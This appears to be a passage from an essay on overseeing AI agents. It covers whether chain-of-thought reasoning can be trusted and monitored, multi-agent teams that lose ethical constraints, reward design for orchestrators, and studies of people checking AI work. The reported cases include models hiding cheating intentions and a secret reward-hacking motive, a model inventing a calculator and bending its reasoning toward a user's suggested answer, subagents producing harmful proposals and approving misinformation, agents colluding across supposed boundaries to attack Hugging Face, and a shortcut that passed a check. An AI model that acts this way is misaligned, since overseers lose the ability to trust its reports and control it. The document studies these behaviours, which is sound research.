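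How faithful these chains are depends heavily on the test, so a faithfulness figure means little without a description of the test. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions, asking in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes wrote plausible arguments for answering yes to both. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for some production models, but it was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

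Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its visible reasoning can hide those intentions without stopping the behaviour. If cheating is still rewarded and only admitting it is penalised, training favours cheating without admitting it.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a similar history. Another team had trained it to exploit known faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and had penalised it for mentioning those faults. When asked, the model did not disclose this motive, but a feature representing the faults was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried. In one example, the model sometimes added an unrequested rhyme, which reward models supposedly also score highly. Suppressing the related features cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%.

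OpenAI now aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly advises AI developers not to train this reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal.

Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose chains of thought earlier training had degraded. Such a reward does not ensure that an explanation is accurate. The carrying explanation, for example, predicts the answer 95 perfectly but misdescribes how the model added.

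### Results from 2026

Recent work suggests that written steps are more trustworthy when a model needs them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and found that how much the errors affected what followed depended on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot perform well without it. The effect of model size is less clear. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes findings that larger models not specially trained for reasoning bypass their written steps, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of their later training.

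A correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the correctness of models' answers and their faithfulness to the stated steps, though models were more uncertain when their answers were less faithful.

36 + 59 was easy enough for Claude 3.5 Haiku to do without writing anything down. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks this way, which is one reason to expect their visible reasoning to reveal less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that better base models can do more reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in one. Using these as rough proxies, the paper concluded that models will become harder to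 monitor as they grow more capable. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told they were being monitored. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar decline in monitorability from the institute's own tests of models before release.

Visible reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI found that monitors that could read it did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that overseers don't usually need the reasoning to be completely faithful, only to contain enough information to identify the behaviour they care about. For example, a pipeline agent could misdescribe how it added two revenue figures and still write plainly that it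 intends to change the test.

### Human headings on an agent's report

An agent that repaired the pipeline by trial and error still has to write something under the manager's heading "diagnosis". It learned to write such reports from people, who usually give the diagnosis before the fix. Its report could be wrong in the same way as the language model's explanation that it carried the one, even if the agent isn't trying to mislead the manager.

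Such a report can still help to check the result. If the agent reports that duplicate rows enter at the refunds step, an engineer can inspect that step. The report is much weaker evidence of which other explanations the agent tried or what else it changed. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence of both, and comparing it with the report would reveal an invented order of work. But the log does not record the computation inside the model, so it cannot show why the agent chose each command.

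*Position* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's stated reasons predict its behaviour. The tester changes the input in a way that should matter if the reasons are true, then checks whether the model responds accordingly. The engineer could give the agent a second copy of the pipeline in which the refunds step is sound but the totals are still too high. An agent that relied on its stated diagnosis should look elsewhere for the fault. If it submits the same patch, the diagnosis probably had little to do with its choice. This test would not detect the false account of addition, because carrying and the parallel paths give the same answer whenever both work. That error would also be harmless for most purposes.

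Before calling an inaccurate report deceitful, an overseer needs evidence that the agent withheld something or shaped its account to get a result. Lindsey and colleagues had some evidence of this for the model with the secret motive, since the features it did not disclose were active and affected its answers. For addition, they concluded only that the model had a skill it could not accurately describe.

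When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer, five times the cosine, was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the suggested answer changed, the model changed its reasoning to reach it. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model gave the correct result whatever the user suggested. An overseer can check an agent's report in the same way, by varying what the reader seems to want and seeing whether the stated steps change to match.

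If training penalises the agent for reporting that it edited the code before finding the fault, the agent may learn to leave this out of its reports and keep editing first. Limiting its write access would enforce the manager's order of steps without rewarding that omission.

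## Teams of AI agents with assigned roles

A developer can also enforce the manager's order by giving each stage of the repair to a different agent. If one subagent diagnoses the fault in the pipeline and another writes the fix, the diagnosis has to come first, and an overseer can read the message between them. Developers mostly build such teams for speed, because several agents can work at once and each has less to keep track of. But an agent that sees only its own part may not know what the whole job requires.

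In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that ran on the same model. The agents in a team had different roles, communicated, and worked towards a common goal. Researchers at Anthropic led the study.

### The same model alone and in a team

The researchers built 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution conflicts with the way Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Ten are requests to a simulated consultancy and are modelled on conduct that led to large penalties in the United States. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. It mentions that lower-income households and some minority communities bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent as other customers, partly through late fees and repeated refinancing.

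The consultancy had managers, specialists in areas such as cost analysis, and interns who searched the web. They emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request with a list of the roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. Because both setups involved role-playing, it is less likely that role-playing alone explains any difference.

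A software team handled the other two tasks. Its project manager divides the job and assigns the parts to coders, who share a codebase and approve one another's work. One task is to recommend 50 news articles that will attract the most views, from a collection in which false articles are more popular on average. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

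For the software tasks, the ethics score depends on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. For the consultancy, language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. The consultancy score therefore measures how closely a proposal follows Anthropic's own standard, and Shen and colleagues don't present it as a general measure of ethics.

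With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the 7-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which were more common among single agents and received high ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

For the bank, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. One team proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. The single agent scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, while the team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

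Human raters found a similar difference when they judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to judge what each proposal would do, not how it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The language models' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were not specialists in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

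The teams' advantage in business value is harder to interpret. The business rubric lowers the score of a proposal that turns to a "different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", and rewards cutting costs as much as possible. A single agent that offers the bank a fairer kind of loan loses points almost by definition, so the two scores partly measure the same choice.

### Constraints missing from the subtask

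Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved worse. A manager agent usually gave each subagent a narrow job, and the subagents tended to ignore any constraint that the job description left out. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that produced financial projections or searched the web did their work without considering them. Single agents saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics explicitly.

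One pair of runs on the news task shows how a constraint can get lost. The instructions asked for at least 5 million views and allowed false articles to make up no more than 5% of the 50 recommendations. The single agent multiplied each article's predicted popularity by

$$1 - 0.7 \times \text{risk of misinformation}$$

so an article with a risk of 0.9 lost 63% of its score. The team's program ranked articles by

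$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

which moves an article up the list if it is more likely to be false. False articles made up 20% of the single agent's recommendations and 88% of the team's. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

The team's documentation still listed minimising misinformation as a goal, because a different agent had written it. It also gave the limit as 20% instead of 5%. A reviewer would have had to compare the documentation with the program to find the fault, because the documentation described a sensible aim and the program did rank articles by its formula.

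Shen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to neither agent being able to see the other's work, but the coders shared a codebase, so either could probably have opened the other's file. The formula would also make sense in a tool that puts suspicious articles at the top of a list for moderators. The agent that wrote it may have misunderstood the purpose of the ranking subtask rather than decided to sacrifice accuracy for views.

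The approval step did not reliably catch such faults. In another run, a coder wrote an evaluation script that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced ranking itself, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it was consistent with their own.

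In the consultancy, some agents objected by email. Agents busy with their own subtasks ignored these emails and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Others kept the harmful recommendation and added a cautionary sentence. None of the agents that noticed the problem could stop the proposal.

This makes refusals much less effective. Suppose a single agent refuses a certain request, and so produces no proposal, in 30% of its runs. If five agents decide independently and any willing one can finish the job, the team refuses only when all five do, in 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of runs. Copies of one model wouldn't decide independently, so the true rate would be somewhere between 0.2% and 30%. People can also exploit a division like this deliberately by splitting harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

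Like Dietterich's maze robot, the subagents in these examples pursued their own subtasks without knowing what the rest of the job required. Copying the missing constraint into each subtask would help with constraints someone has thought to write down. A single agent can also apply unwritten constraints, because it knows what the work is for. Giving every subagent the full original request would restore some of that knowledge, but would also give each one more to read, reducing one of the benefits of splitting the job.

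### Is the division to blame?

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of task decomposition, because team members also exchange many messages, revise one another's ideas and try more approaches than a single agent does. On the sepsis task, for example, single agents mostly gave a language model a plain instruction with no worked examples, while the teams tried a wider range of methods. A longer search for profitable solutions could find more harmful ones even if every agent had the full instructions. A cleaner experiment would run the same team twice, once with the full list of constraints in every subtask and once without.

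Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles and lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the team's structure. They also report that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap.

The choice of model mattered much more. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, and fitted the scores to

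$$\text{score} = a + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 TN$$

where *T* is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, *N* is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1, and *a* is the baseline for a single Opus 4.1 agent. The effect of working in a team is β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. For ethics in the consultancy, these are −0.483 and −0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1.

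| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The ethics gap nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task, so dividing the work does not by itself make a team behave worse. But the teams' business advantage almost disappeared on the same tasks. It is unclear whether the newer subagents had learned to follow constraints missing from their instructions, or whether the teams had stopped finding solutions that a single agent would not find.

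On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both the team and the single agent by about 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. The Opus 4.5 team scored about 0.07 higher than a single agent using the older model. A developer who compared only the two teams would see the improvement and might not notice that the Opus 4.5 team still behaved worse than a single Opus 4.5 agent.

Averages can also hide rare failures. In two of the consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about influencing voters, some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores. An overseer worried about a few serious cases would need to look at those runs separately.

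Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but two OpenAI models showed little or no gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini had trouble working as a team and often failed to send emails in the right format. Since OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded the OpenAI models on criteria from OpenAI's published guidelines. They then found differences in only some scenarios, including a 1.4-point difference for the bank.

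These results come from 12 tasks designed to create a conflict between profit and ethics, so they don't show how often ordinary teams misbehave. But they give developers a reason to test the team as well as the model it runs on.

People divided the work in the consultancy by choosing the roles, while an AI project manager wrote the subtasks in the software team. Constraints went missing in both. The gap for Opus 4.1 was larger in the consultancy, but the tasks and scoring were too different to conclude that the human division of work was worse.

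### An orchestrator that learns to divide

Newer systems often let an AI agent decide how to divide the whole task. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a team in which one agent, the orchestrator, creates the others during the work. The orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and instructions, then combines the results. It therefore controls both how the task is divided and what each subagent can do. An overseer who wants a subagent to have only the permissions it needs for its part would have to check the orchestrator's choice or impose a limit from outside.

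*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents, with no fixed roles or workflow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey published in May 2026, calls it the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, although Moonshot has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

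Only the orchestrator learns during this training, and the subagents stay fixed. If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which of them deserved credit for a result, since a team can reach the right answer despite a subagent's mistake or fail although most subagents did well. The orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

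where *r*<sub>perf</sub> measures the quality of the final result and the other two terms encourage useful division. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much those terms count.

Without *r*<sub>parallel</sub>, which rewards creating subagents, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. This resembles the trivial solution in option learning, in which one option covers the entire task. But the orchestrator could hack *r*<sub>parallel</sub> by starting many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The *r*<sub>finish</sub> term discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks. The orchestrator might still earn that reward by assigning very easy subtasks, so *r*<sub>finish</sub> can't guarantee a sensible division either.

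Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result. By then the orchestrator has had a chance to learn which divisions work, and it is no longer rewarded for splitting tasks for the sake of it. But the final reward doesn't favour subtasks that people can understand or check.

Training also limits the time a job may take, measured in critical steps. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

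$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose a research task needs 60 steps of searching. An agent working alone takes 60 critical steps. If an orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that take 20 steps each in parallel, the total is 21 critical steps. If it divides the work unevenly, into 50, 5 and 5 steps, the total is 51. Adding ten subagents that each take five pointless steps would leave the balanced total at 21. The measure neither rewards nor penalises adding them, even though an overseer would have 50 more steps to read.

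The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. But the single agent reached 74.9% when it could discard its history as its working memory filled up, which means that much of the improvement doesn't require dividing the task. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

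Some of the roles could belong to a human team. Kimi's website, for instance, gives an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker as examples of subagents. But a familiar job title doesn't guarantee that the subagent does the job well.

Subagents return only the results relevant to the task, not a full record of their work. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator can miss a concern that a subagent leaves out of its result, much as Shen and colleagues' teams did. Moonshot's tests of the swarm measured accuracy and speed, not whether its subagents also drop ethical constraints. An overseer with access to the subagents' full logs could learn more than the orchestrator can.

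Fixed roles have a practical advantage because a developer can write the same constraints into each one and test every handover before the system goes into use. If the division of work is learned instead, the handovers change from task to task, so the overseer has to record and check them as they happen.

### When a task has clean breaks

*When to Use Subagents* proposes a way to tell which tasks are worth dividing. It treats each step of a job as a point in a network and links an earlier step *i* to a later step *t* if the later action would do noticeably worse without the earlier one:

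$$Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, H_t \setminus \{x_i\}) < Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, H_t) - \delta$$

Here *Q* is the agent's expected score after taking action *aₜ*, given its current observation *oₜ* and its work history *Hₜ*. The left-hand side removes step *xᵢ* from that history, and δ sets how far the score must drop to count. A link is a bridge if removing it would split the network into separate pieces.

Suppose an agent researches hotel prices in two cities and recommends one of them. The steps for each city depend closely on one another, but only one figure per city passes to the recommendation. The two links that carry those figures are bridges, so a separate subagent could research each city. The pipeline repair has few bridges, because the agent learns something about the fault from every failed edit and uses it in several later steps. The manager's boundary between finding the fault and fixing it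 cuts many of the links between these steps.

The study compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work among subagents and with its own method, SAIGE. SAIGE creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. The table gives the scores using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Type of task | Single agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
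| Writing a whole software project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday requests | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods all did worse than a single agent on the two kinds of programming task, but most did better on research and everyday requests. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, except that the single agent narrowly beat SAIGE on both programming tests. The researchers later examined the runs and found fewer bridges in the programming tasks, which fits their explanation.

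Adding agents did not reliably help. On the everyday requests, SAIGE scored 71.8 with at most four agents and 64.0 with at most six. Letting subagents create subagents, up to three levels deep, lowered the four-agent score to 63.2. These tasks averaged 2.8 bridges, which would divide them into roughly four parts.

When the system wrongly predicts a bridge, it divides the task where no clean break exists, and a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. In the study, avoiding false bridges was more closely related to good performance than finding every real one. Predictions were far from perfect because an orchestrator has to divide the task before it is clear how the work will go.

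An overseer could conveniently check the work at a bridge, since so little information crosses it. But the definition of a dependency counts only information that affects the expected score. If the score measures only page views, the instruction to avoid false articles may not count, because removing it doesn't make the agent's next action score worse. Nothing might then seem to be missing at the boundary, even though an important constraint should have crossed it. The study tested performance and cost, not whether the subagents followed such constraints.

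### Agents that were supposed to be separate

The boundaries that developers set between agents may also fail to separate them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents formed their own hierarchy, in which one assigned jobs to others. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which omitted a small part of the activity, so the details are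 less certain than the overall finding. Nobody had approved the agents' division of labour, and an overseer who treated the 1,200 runs as separate pieces of evidence would have been badly misled. Before relying on a boundary between agents, an overseer needs to test whether information can cross it, and then keep monitoring for contact while the agents work.

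## People checking an agent's work part by part

Even if the boundaries between agents hold, someone still has to check the agents' work. Dividing a job can make checking easier without making the agents much more accurate. In *SheetMind* (2025, since revised), Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested a spreadsheet-editing AI system on all 221 tasks of a standard benchmark.

In the simplest version, one agent receives the whole instruction and carries it out one operation at a time. The researchers then added a manager agent, a reflection agent, or both. The manager splits the instruction into subtasks and gives each a share of the allowed steps, and the reflection agent reviews every operation. The researchers called a failure detectable if a subtask never finished or a required item, such as a chart, was missing. Otherwise they called it silent, meaning the workbook looked plausible but its contents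 were wrong.

The table gives the results with the language model GPT-5-mini. The last column follows from the others.

| Version | Correct | Silent errors | Detectable failures | Finished-looking workbooks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.2% | 33.0% | 11.8% | 37% |
| With manager | 56.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% | 31% |
| With reflection | 59.7% | 35.3% | 5.0% | 37% |
| With both | 58.4% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 29% |

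On its own, the manager added only three correct workbooks. If it had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about two thirds of the time (p = 0.678). The evidence that it reduced silent errors is stronger. With the manager, 31 silent errors disappeared and 13 new ones appeared, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time (p = 0.010). The effect was larger when the system already had a reflection agent.

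Overall, the manager produced 18 fewer silent errors, 15 more detectable failures and 3 more successes. This matters because an overseer can send back an unfinished job but has no particular reason to open a workbook that looks complete. However, 31% of the workbooks that looked finished were wrong, so completion was weak evidence of correctness.

Visible failures may also become rarer as models improve. With both extra agents, the share of failures in which the system never finished fell from 59% with GPT-3.5 to 30% with GPT-5, while the share with wrong values rose from 24% to 34%.

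The reflection agent's usefulness depended on the question it was asked. Chen and colleagues first asked it whether the workbook now satisfied the subtask. It answered no 76% of the time, mostly after operations that had run successfully, because later steps were still to come. When they asked only whether the operation had achieved its own stated purpose, it answered no 4% of the time. The second question is much better suited to checking a single step, but the agent can't use it to detect a step whose purpose was wrong.

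### Correct answers to the wrong questions

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes such a case. A planner splits a question into smaller ones, and separate search agents look up the answers. Each agent receives only its own question and returns a short report. A third model, which stays the same throughout the experiments, writes the final answer.

One question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A capable planner first asked who Hugh's father was, then asked for the father's mother, and the system correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie. A much smaller planner asked for Hugh's mother instead. The search agent correctly found Anne Livingstone. The planner then asked about Anne's parents, and the system answered Helenor Hay. In symbols, the question was

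$$\text{mother}(\text{father}(\text{Hugh}))$$

but the planner had followed the mother's line:

$$\text{mother}(\text{mother}(\text{Hugh}))$$

An overseer who compared each report with its sources would find no mistake, because the fault is in how the question was divided. A reviewer can see this just by comparing the first subquestion with the original question.

The "paternal grandmother" example fits a broader result, though leading models would rarely misread that phrase. Cai and colleagues kept the smallest search agent and replaced the smallest planner with the largest. On 3,869 questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the search agent as well raised the share only to 41.8%. The planner also reads the reports and decides when to stop, so better division of the task may not explain the whole gain.

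A division can also leave out the question that matters. The review missed a secret transfer of funds because no subtask covered whether the agent was acting suspiciously. That case comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which an AI model split each question into about nine subtasks and sent people the ones where its confidence was low. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a search. It did not rise on three sets of questions about deception, and it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 122 questions. The gain on long texts may also owe little to human judgement, since people received only 0.5% of those subtasks.

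### Feeling in control

If the division itself needs checking, one way to do it is to show people the division and let them change it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that do this. In Stepwise, the AI proposes one subgoal at a time, with its assumptions and code, and the user can edit each before the next appears. Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases that the researchers chose: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. The agent therefore sets the boundaries in Stepwise, while humans set most of them in Phasewise.

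Eighteen people with experience of data analysis in Python used both tools and an ordinary chat tool, completing two tasks with each. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI always made mistakes if nobody intervened. For example, one task asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, but the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands, and the AI missed some of them. Participants knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes. When they believed they had the right result, the experimenter checked it and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

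Participants felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat tool, and said checking was easier. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they declared the task finished with a fault still in it. The experimenter gave 13 hints for the chat tool, 10 for Phasewise and 8 for Stepwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). Success and completion time didn't differ clearly either.

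With 18 participants, the study can't rule out a real benefit. Eight hints instead of thirteen would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up in a larger group. The study does show that people can feel clearly more in control without a clear increase in the number of faults they find. One participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step in Stepwise. That is reasonable if the faults are inside the steps, but it could lead someone to skip the final check that would expose a bad division of the task. Several participants also disliked not knowing which step would come next.

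Showing the whole plan in advance addresses that complaint, but people may trust a bad plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who worked with an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning, by correcting the plan, and in execution, by intervening as the agent worked.

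Taking part helped users repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results. But it did not help them trust the agent only when the agent was right. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled users into trusting an agent that was wrong. In some tasks, users' changes made the plan worse. Taking part also demanded more mental effort and lowered users' confidence in their decisions.

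Being involved made participants feel more in control in one study and less confident in the other. Neither feeling reliably indicated whether the result was correct.

### Faults inside a single function

Smaller parts may not make checking reliable either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks, each of which involved writing one Python function with a coding agent's help. Participants had a written list of requirements, could read and run the code, and could question the agent. Few subtasks in real software work would be this small or this well specified.

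The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the function was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not.

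Participants left the defect in place in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far the checking got in each task:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent-defect tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
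| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was doing some extra checking without examining a relevant risk. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it.

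Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the second half of the session, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the evidence better. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after), so an overseer's manager would have seen almost no sign of the improvement from it.

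Time spent was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on the ones they got wrong. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

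A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for reviewing a long series of subtasks, because most will be correct and the extra care will fade.

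The defects were artificial, and the share people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate would not apply to other work. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that people can judge a small part well. Programming experience seemed to help, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

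### Dividing until every result can be verified

In Tomašev and colleagues' "contract-first decomposition", a delegator keeps splitting any subtask whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to check. If the delegator lacks the expertise to inspect a result, a trusted third party, such as a human expert or a specialised auditing agent, can inspect it.

This is a sensible rule for preventing work that can't be checked, and it would rule out a subtask such as "make sure the pipeline is reliable". But the bad plan for finding Hugh's grandmother satisfies it. A reviewer can look up precise answers to both "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's mother?" and the question about Anne's parents. Neither question needs to be split further, and splitting them would only add correct facts about the wrong side of the family.

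A stricter reading would also require someone to verify the final answer, since the original question is also a task that a person gave the system. That would catch the mistake, but nobody could simply look up the answer, which is why the planner divided the question. To verify "Helenor Hay", a reviewer would have to identify Hugh's father and then the father's mother, in effect working out the correct division independently.

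It is cheaper to check the division as a separate claim: if these two answers are right, do they settle the original question? Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose each lookup is right 95% of the time, the division is right 80% of the time, and a wrong division always gives a wrong answer. The system is then right in

$$0.8 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.72$$

or 72% of cases. Perfect checking of both lookups would raise this to 80%. Perfect checking of the division alone would raise it to 90%.

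A reviewer can check a division by trying it on a case with a known answer. Applied to King Charles III, the faulty plan would give the Queen Mother, his maternal grandmother, instead of Princess Alice of Battenberg, his paternal grandmother. This test is often easier than judging a plan by how plausible it looks, which participants in the study by He and colleagues found hard.

The rule's second weakness is that an available check may be a poor one. The billing function came with automated checks, so a delegator could reasonably have stopped dividing the task there, but those checks never tested a refund. Adding more checks helps less if they all miss the same errors, as with the ten papers that rested on one assumption. Using AI reviewers may not help either, since those in the consultancy's sister software team often approved work after running only the existing tests.

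Checking a result can also fail to reveal how an agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

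Splitting the analysis into one calculation per fly would have exposed this shortcut, because most of the individual averages would have been missing, so the rule would have worked well here if the delegator had kept dividing. But more pieces also mean more handovers, and Passi and Singh describe an error that arises during a handover. One program numbers the frames of a video from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between the programs without adjusting the numbering, every label ends up on the neighbouring frame. Both programs run without errors, and the graph of the fly's leg movements still looks plausible. A reviewer could expose the shift by marking one frame of a test video and checking whether the label comes out on the same frame.
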